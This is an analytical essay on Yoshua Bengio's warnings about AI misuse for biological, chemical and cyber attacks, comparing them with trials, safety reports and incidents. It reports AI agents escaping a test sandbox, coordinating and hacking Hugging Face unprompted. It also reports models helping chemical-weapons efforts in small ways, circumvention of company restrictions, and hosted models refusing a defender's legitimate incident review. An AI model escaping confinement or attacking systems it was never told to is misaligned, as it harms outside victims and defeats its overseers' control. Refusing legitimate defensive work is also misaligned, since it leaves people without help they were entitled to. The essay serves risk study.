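# Yoshua Bengio on AI misuse for biological, chemical and cyber attacks

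## Who Yoshua Bengio is and what he argues about misuse

Yoshua Bengio, born in Paris in 1964, is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies almost all of today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993 and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he was scientific director until 2025. CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) called him the most cited scientist alive. In 2023 he came to think that his field was heading in a dangerous direction, and he has since worked mainly on the risks of AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, with $40 million from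 philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The governments of Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million, according to Bengio's open letter of October 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*.

For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he gave little thought to harmful uses of work that seemed so far from human ability. He changed his mind over some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023, he recalled that he first looked for the model's failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. He worried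 about misuse because these models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge, and someone could turn an innocuous one to malicious ends by prompting it (giving it written instructions) or fine-tuning it (training it a little further), at almost no cost and with less skill than this used to take. A BBC headline in May 2023 described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but he denies ever having said so.

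Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. It differs from loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its operators did not choose and they cannot readily stop it. Dual-use knowledge or technology, such as molecular biology, serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when Bengio warned the US Senate about it in 2023, but it has not been one for a long time.

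### The argument of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Bengio appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The case about misuse in Bengio's *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) is spread over two sections, and he does not number its steps. Put in order, it goes like this:

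1. Knowledge that serves medicine or software also serves weapons.
2. An AI system's competence is separate from its goal, so a user can swap in a bad goal by changing the instructions.
3. A plain-language interface opens that competence to people who are not experts.
4. Automation removes people from the loop, so an attack takes less human work.

He concludes from these that many more non-experts and malicious actors gain dangerous abilities. He says AI will "lower the barrier to entry", meaning that it reduces the skill, time or money a person needs.

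The claim about dual-use knowledge is the least controversial of the four. Bengio's example is an AI system developed with molecular biology data, which can help design medicines but could also help design a biological or chemical weapon if a bad actor asked for one. He makes the same point about programming skill, which can also be used to write computer viruses. Textbooks can be misused in these ways too, so his argument depends on what AI adds to them.

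Bengio uses an analogy from economics to separate an AI system's competence from its goals. When Company A hires Company B, the contract sets what B must deliver, but B's competence doesn't depend on the contract. He argues that an AI system's goals are easy to replace, because the same model that summarizes a report will generate disinformation if someone rewrites its instructions. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which loosely ties competence to acceptable goals, but Bengio thought this training was too weak to rely on. In a later submission to the Senate, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he pointed out that researchers had stripped the protections from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars.

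Llama 2 is an open-weight model, though, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still moderate its use, change what the model will do, or cut a user off, as Amodei told senators in Hendrix's *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (2023). The claim that anyone can swap the goal is therefore almost entirely true of open-weight models, and true of other models to the extent that their safeguards fail. In the latest edition of the international report that Bengio chairs, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that getting harmful outputs past safeguards had become harder, but that users sometimes still managed it.

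In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, Bengio argues that the danger of a technology depends on how powerful it is, how autonomously it acts and how many people can get hold of it. Nuclear weapons are very powerful, but the material and equipment are hard to obtain and very few people control the weapons. Anyone can download software or use an AI model over the internet, generally without a licence, and since ChatGPT they can do so in plain language, without knowing how to program. As evidence that this already mattered, his testimony cited cases of non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving advice about dangerous pathogens and software vulnerabilities.

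Bengio's example of automation was AutoGPT, a program that let a question-answering model take actions on the internet without a person approving each step. Amodei told the same hearing that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet", though he expected them to become so. Bengio later described an extreme version, in which an autonomous system orders what it needs and hires people who may not realize what they are helping to assemble.

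Bengio describes some misuse risks as present and others as future. He gave it as fact in 2023 that knowledge is dual-use, that an AI system's goals are easy to swap, and that misuse is open to non-experts. He called deliberate misuse "already a possibility with present systems", and said it was "likely" that current and upcoming systems lower the barrier to it. He described automation as under way but full autonomy as still to come. He also placed in the future superhuman ability, which he said would make every kind of misuse worse.

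The argument also depends on two premises that are missing from the testimony. The first is that somebody wants to do the harm. Bengio addresses this in the FAQ, where he says that many people in history have done terrible things and that it takes only a few of them with access to a very dangerous technology. The second is that a lack of know-how has been holding such people back. Bengio grants in the testimony that these attacks were possible before AI, so his claim is that AI increases the number of people who could carry one out. Widely available expert advice from AI would increase that number a lot if know-how is the main obstacle, but much less if the main obstacles are equipment, materials and hands-on experience. Which obstacle matters most seems to be the central question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a pathogen, which someone has to make in a laboratory,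 as for an attack that happens entirely on computers.

### Putting probabilities on it

The FAQ also contains a small piece of mathematics, which shows how misuse and loss of control fit together in his thinking. Bengio asks the reader to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company can afford.
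- B: given A, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

$$P_A \times \left(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\right) \times (1 - P_D).$$

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B (misuse) and C (a route to loss of control) happens, assuming they are independent. The risk from misuse alone is therefore $P_A \times P_B \times (1 - P_D)$. He gives no values of his own and suggests polling experts from several fields.

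Most of the work is done by the words "someone on Earth". If access is wide, B becomes likely even when almost everybody is harmless. Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much, and this is only right when the risk is small to begin with. Suppose a million people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a catastrophic instruction. About a hundred of them will do it, and $P_B$ is practically 1. Cut access to a thousand people and $P_B$ falls to about 10%. That is a tenfold reduction and well worth having, but it is a long way from a thousandfold. (The numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the thousand are no more trustworthy than the million. Vetting them would help further.)

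Statement A is about superhuman AI, but in his statement of 6 December 2023 for a Senate forum on AI risk, Bengio argued that an AI system could cause catastrophic harm without surpassing humans on every intellectual task. His example is a system that is poor at most things but can design a deadly virus that spreads easily, a skill that would be enough to make it very dangerous. He had made the same point in the June FAQ, where he noted that a virus, which has essentially no intelligence, could destroy humanity.

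A frontier model's silly mistakes, of the kind Bengio looked for in ChatGPT, are weak evidence of whether it is dangerous, because the danger depends on how good it is at the specific harmful task. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of real models "jagged", because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Only tests of a particular skill can show whether a model is dangerously good at it.

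### The dates he gave

Bengio estimated when AI risks might arrive in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), comments for the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. He expected misuse to pose direct threats to the democratic process and national security within 1 to 3 years. For loss of control, he wrote "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". He almost certainly wrote the comments in late July or early August 2023, because they cite his Senate testimony of 25 July and he prepared them for a working group meeting on 3 August. Counting from August 2023, his range for misuse is August 2024 to August 2026, and his early date for loss of control is August 2028.

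Bengio's forecast about misuse is broad. He predicted threats rather than a successful attack, and he did not single out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A serious campaign of faked election videos would arguably fulfill the forecast. It is also not entirely consistent with the testimony from about a week earlier, which described misuse as already possible. He probably thought that a person could do some harm with the models of 2023, but that harm on a national scale was at least a year away.

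### Chair and advocate

Since late 2023 Bengio has also spoken about these risks as head of the International AI Safety Report (the "Safety Report"), a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. Governments asked for the review that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and the British government chose him to lead it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

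A team of more than 30 people writes the report, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominators but not the United States. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. Not all contributors share Bengio's views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about dramatic AI forecasts, served as an adviser and a writer respectively. However, Mila staff make up part of the secretariat, so the process is not fully independent of Bengio, who chairs it.

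Bengio and the other writers, rather than the governments, have full discretion over the Safety Report's content, and he has ultimate responsibility for it. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to a disclaimer at the front, does not necessarily represent the views of its chair. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what a large and mixed group could accept, but weaker evidence of what Bengio himself believes.

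Bengio and colleagues wrote the report because of what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the dilemma is sharpest, and leaves governments to choose between acting early and waiting.

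Speaking for himself, Bengio told the senators that he leaned "towards prudence" and that governments should not wait for a crisis. He best explains how he reconciles this with being a scientist in an August 2023 essay, where he retells a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the chance of one at about 10%, thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that people who have to make decisions should take precautions anyway.

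Bengio's statements about misuse differ between the two roles. In February 2026, the Safety Report said it was difficult to assess how far material barriers still stop people from obtaining biological and chemical weapons. That September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* listed catastrophic misuse, "for example by terrorists", first among three global threats and called for the licensing of frontier AI.

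## Biological and chemical weapons: the claim and the evidence

Bengio made his boldest claim about biological and chemical weapons in his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he said that many more non-experts and malicious actors would "now" be able to design them. Later in the testimony he said it was hard to have strong guarantees that a superhuman AI system couldn't design these weapons from publicly available knowledge. Researchers can test the first claim because it is about the present, whereas the second is about the future and is hard to dispute.

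In interviews since then he has mostly talked about what AI could do. On a podcast in December 2025 he discussed AI putting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within reach of more people. Business Today (2026) quoted him on 19 January as saying that the technology for designing new medicines "could also be used to design new pathogens". At Davos that month he told a World Economic Forum podcast that people could use a very powerful AI system from one country to cause "a new pandemic that would harm people in a third country". On the same podcast he called himself "really agnostic" about whether AI systems with very dangerous capabilities were years away or a decade or two.

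In February 2026 Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The examples in the article were deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation, not weapons.

### The evidence he had in 2023

Two of the papers that Bengio linked in his testimony reported something like an experiment on weapons. Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, outlined how to obtain them and suggested where someone without laboratory skills could get help. The safeguards of the time did little to keep beginners from getting these fairly specific answers.

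The exercise could not show uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as internet search alone. No second group of students spent the hour with a search engine, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked in a laboratory. Bengio also slightly overstated what the chatbots did when he wrote that they gave advice "to design pandemic-grade pathogens", since they had mostly pointed to pathogens that scientists already knew about.

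Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, did the chemical experiment in 2022. Their AI tool normally steered away from toxic molecules, and they used it to look for them instead. In six hours it proposed 40,000, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still cited. The experiment is good evidence for Bengio's point that an AI system's goal is easy to replace. But the researchers did not make the molecules, and making a weapon takes much more than predicting that a molecule is toxic. They were also specialists using their own software, so we can learn little from the experiment about what novices can do.

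In a 2023 paper that Bengio also cited, Jonas Sandbrink explained why chatbots and specialised design tools need separate treatment. Chatbots may increase the number of people who can make a known weapon, while design tools may increase the harm that the most skilled people can do. Bengio's January 2026 remark about new pathogens is about design tools, and it has some support. According to the 2026 Safety Report, researchers recently used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though one that infects bacteria rather than people. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

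### From "no strong evidence" to "could not rule out"

The interim Safety Report of May 2024, written by a group Bengio chaired, could not confirm what he had told the Senate ten months earlier. It found no strong evidence that the general-purpose AI of the time posed this threat. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did.

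The January 2025 edition gave a more worrying assessment, reporting that new models could write technical instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpassed plans by experts with doctorates. It said that their usefulness to a novice was uncertain and that a real attempt would still take substantial resources and expertise. The February 2026 edition found that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that "substantial uncertainty" remained about what this meant for risk in practice.

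The best known of those tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions are about fixing problems that come up in virology experiments, practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the expert virologists, who averaged about 22% even though they could use the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialities. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong, and the problems were already written down for it. A novice in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer and then carry out the fix.

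In 2025 the three leading American developers began to release models with extra safeguards:

- Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that more testing would.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "High" capability, which in its framework means able to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It called this a "precautionary approach" and said that it lacked "definitive evidence".
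- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the company's first model to set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

"Could not rule out" is a much weaker statement than "found", so these releases do not prove that the models were dangerous, though people often cite them as proof. A company that finds meaningful help has seen people do better with its model, whereas one that cannot rule it out has test results that fit either answer, which may be because the model is capable or because the tests are poor. Once a model does well on the easier tests, developers can no longer point to poor scores as reassurance, and this can happen before anyone has shown that the model helps a real person. Extra safeguards were a sensible response to that uncertainty, but they do not show that anyone measured uplift.

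Studies that tried to measure uplift gave mixed results. Early ones, including work by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, found effects that were small or absent and generally not statistically significant. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards found that the model helped participants substantially compared with using the internet alone. These studies had small samples, their participants may not have been typical, and newer models soon made the results out of date. Most of the research dealt with plans and information rather than laboratory work, partly because a realistic study of weapon-making could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore rely on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

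### The objection from hands-on skill

The main objection to Bengio's claim is that information was never the real obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials that governments regulate, and skill that comes from practice, which scholars call tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the classic case for tacit knowledge in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of state and terrorist weapons programmes. According to Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, a 2025 RAND report similarly concluded that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. The 2026 Safety Report attributes the objection to "some experts" and does not try to settle it.

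The best evidence on the question came out in the same month as that edition, too late to be included. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Half studied biological subjects. They worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

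The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

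The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The difference is far from statistically significant, and a large uplift would have put the AI group ahead.

The secondary results were somewhat better for AI. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was a little wider and significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion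 rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, a doubling, so the result could not rule out either.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing those tasks. A null result from such a trial is evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

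Participants' experience with the models helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see their models as less helpful, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices could not reliably spot these errors.

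These findings only partly support the objection about hands-on skill. Growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge passed on by a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. The wrong DNA sequences were a failure of the model's knowledge rather than of hands-on skill, and newer models tend to fix such failures. The trial could not test the rest of the objection because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all of the materials, which a person working in secret would not have.

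### Newer models and more skilled users

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are old. Participants mainly used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3 and its contemporaries. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. All of these models are now well behind the frontier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they also expect people to get better at using AI.

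Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that one determined amateur could master difficult practical work, which matters because Bengio's argument depends on only a few such people, while a trial measures the average participant. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the work involves keeping living material alive. Brent and McKelvey also draw on past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses, which are more directly relevant to biology. RAND published their paper too, so it has published work on both sides.

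AI may also matter more to people who already have the skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. The users or their suppliers had got around the company's regional restrictions, and some had concealed the purpose of the work. When Claude refused requests from one group's platform, the platform sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. In another case, Anthropic's filters had limited a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical. In a third, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

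Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists meant harm, so the cases are not established misuse. In a passage quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the company took them as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of dual-use research linked to states that evade its controls. The scientists were trained and had laboratories, some with state support, whereas Bengio's testimony had stressed non-experts. National security specialists still tend to share his worry. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 of them in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They named less-skilled actors and states as the chief concern. The survey reflects informed opinion and adds no new measurement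 of the risk.

### Where developers place their models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could effectively replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its "High" level and the "Critical" level above it.

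Anthropic's wording about CB-1 has become firmer. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This is stronger than "could not rule out", because the company now believes that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon. The judgement still rests on the company's own evaluations, and nobody has repeated the 153-person trial with a model of this generation.

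The company says that none of its models has crossed CB-2, but it is less sure than it used to be. It called the June decision "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its September judgment "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated the definition of the threshold between these two decisions, so they may not be strictly comparable. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

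These thresholds describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of the newest model, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A novice therefore gets dangerous help only if the safeguards fail, or if an open-weight model becomes equally capable.

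### Chemical weapons

Researchers have studied chemical weapons far less than biological ones. Bengio usually names the two together, as do the companies in their thresholds, but nearly all of the evidence above is about biology. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave chemical risks a single section and reported two uplift trials for biology. The 2026 Safety Report acknowledges the same imbalance across the field.

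In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This is one of the few recent findings about chemistry. It shows that safeguards failed to stop the models from helping, but not whether they could have helped enough to make a difference. The biological results cannot answer that either, because chemical weapons require different skills, materials and equipment. Bengio's claim about chemical weapons is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it publicly.

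### How Bengio's wording compares

Bengio's 2023 claim that AI had this capability "now" went further than the evidence. The Safety Report found no strong support for it the following year, and in the 2025 trial, models two years newer than those he was describing gave novices at most a modest advantage. If Anthropic's September 2026 judgement is right, he was about three years early on biology, and the capability he described now exists behind safeguards.

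Bengio's statements of January 2026 are easier to defend. He said that AI "could" help someone to design a pathogen or cause a pandemic, which is compatible with everything in the 2026 Safety Report. The report also says that AI can reduce the expertise needed. They differ mainly in emphasis. He talks about the pandemic, while the report gives as much attention to how the need for equipment, materials and laboratory skill might prevent one.

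## Cyberattacks, and how misuse relates to loss of control

In his 2023 testimony, Bengio warned senators of computer viruses that could defeat current defences. He said less about cyberattacks than about pathogens, but his claims about cyberattacks are easier to check, because criminals and spies already use AI to attack computers and investigators can study the traces. The main objection to his claim about biology, that an attacker needs a laboratory and regulated materials, hardly applies to cyberattacks.

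### What attackers do with AI

According to the February 2026 Safety Report, there was strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. Underground marketplaces sold ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). These made attacks easier for people with less skill. Groups linked to states used models to analyse published software flaws and write code for hacking tools. AI had mostly made known methods faster or let attackers use them on a larger scale, and had not led to new kinds of attack.

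It is much harder to say how many attacks happened because of AI. One of the Safety Report's sources recorded an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks. The report described AI's contribution to the growth in data theft as limited and probably secondary to other causes, and said that better detection can also make attacks look more frequent. It judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, where attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. It also said that some of the data thieves would probably not have acted without AI. This last point matters more to Bengio's argument than the totals, because his claim is about how many people are able to attack.

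The same report described an intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the effort, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, an AI program that takes actions by itself. The attackers were allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group. Bengio cited the campaign in his February 2026 interview with Transformer as an example of how efforts to reduce risk are lagging. He said the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

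The Claude Code campaign is good evidence for Bengio's claim that automation reduces the human work in an attack, but weak evidence about non-experts, since a state-sponsored group presumably has skilled people already. His comparison of speeds is plausible but hard to verify, because researchers can measure how models perform on cyber tests but nobody knows how many attacks go undetected. His claims about open-weight models are better supported, because an attacker can run one privately without any company monitoring its use.

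### Claude Mythos and who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, Anthropic first shared Mythos with a small group of American technology firms whose software supports many of the world's critical systems, so they could start fixing flaws before attackers had a similar model. The Bank of England pressed for British banks to get access too, and worries about the model unexpectedly dominated that month's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

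Bengio objected mainly to who had made the decision. He told Nolan that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about all the companies and countries that had been left out. He wanted a public agency to oversee such choices. His objection is in some tension with his view that fewer people should have access to dangerous systems, since Anthropic had restricted access very tightly. But he had already recognized this problem in 2023, when he asked the senators how to regulate access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals" or large companies.

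He also thought a restricted release would not help for long. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, and China was making rapid progress on open-weight models. He warned that these could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos because users can remove the safeguards. By his estimate, the firms with early access had perhaps half a year to make their repairs before a Chinese developer could match Mythos, or longer if that developer did not release its model.

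### Whether defenders gain as much

One objection is that software owners can use the same AI systems to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. This objection is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because a company can repair software far more quickly than a country can vaccinate its population.

The 2026 Safety Report leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI, and says this depends partly on who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment. It also says defenders have a disadvantage because hospitals and power companies need security tools that work reliably, and there is no standard way to show that an AI tool does, while attackers can use a tool that often fails. Strict safeguards can hinder defenders further, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it.

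Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, saw AI used for both attack and defence in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped the company spot the intrusion and then review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The first models it tried for this review, hosted by other companies, blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines.

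This complicates Bengio's warning about open-weight models, since one of them helped the victim when the safeguarded models would not. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions is a partial solution, and OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into such a programme. This helps organisations that have already applied, but not a small company that has yet to apply when it discovers an attack.

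Bengio seems to accept that defenders benefit, since his complaint about Mythos makes sense only if access to it helps people protect themselves. He worries that the benefit is unevenly spread. He told Nolan that AI can search publicly available code for weaknesses much faster than people can, which could make widely used open-source software a prime target. Bengio has long supported open-source software and still sees benefits for transparency and democracy, but he now thinks it can also be a serious liability. In practice, that depends on whether the volunteers who maintain much of this software get the tools and time to fix the weaknesses AI finds.

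### Three ways to cause harm

Bengio laid out three scenarios in his 2023 testimony:

1. A person uses an AI system as an intentionally harmful tool.
2. An AI system used as a tool does harm that nobody intended.
3. People lose control of an AI system whose goal includes or implies keeping itself running.

The first is misuse. His main example of the second was an algorithm that treats people of colour unfairly when they apply for loans, which he said already happened frequently. He also worried about military staff following a computer's faulty recommendation during a nuclear crisis. He thought the third could emerge "in as little as a few years".

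Bengio connects misuse to loss of control because a person can cause either on purpose. For example, someone might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. That goal could also arise without anyone choosing it, because a system cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. In his formula for catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control can both lead to the same disaster.

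Misuse and loss of control are also connected because they require the same skills. Bengio asked the senators to imagine an AI system with superhuman programming ability, an internet connection and a bank account. He wondered whether it could break into other computers and copy itself there to avoid a shutdown, earn money by fraud, or pay people to work for it. These abilities would be just as useful to a criminal who fully controlled the system. If a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, that is therefore evidence about both risks.

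Bengio's contract analogy for how a user can swap in a bad goal also applies to loss of control. Even a well-meaning client can't anticipate every circumstance in a contract, so a contractor can follow the letter of the agreement while defeating its purpose. Bengio argued that an AI system can exploit loopholes in its goal in the same way, and that people tend to close a loophole only after it has been exploited.

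Preventing loss of control does not necessarily prevent misuse. Bengio described a well-aligned system as one that acts as its operators intend and in agreement with "our values and norms". These two requirements coincide for most operators but conflict for a terrorist. A perfectly obedient AI system would remove the danger of losing control, but it would also be the ideal tool for misuse. Preventing both requires a system that does what its operators want but refuses seriously harmful requests.

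### An attack that nobody ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and no person had told them to do it. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left out the filters it applies to its products. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

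In its later technical report, OpenAI traced the problem to May, when agents with tasks they could not complete began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for installing software. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but they decided there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company took the service offline because agents had compromised it, and it resumed the tests two days later. From 8 July agents were again reaching the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

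Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had found one another and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that the agents had coordinated a hack over several days.

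Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently had not known that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Five months earlier, the Safety Report had noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous real-world cyberattack.

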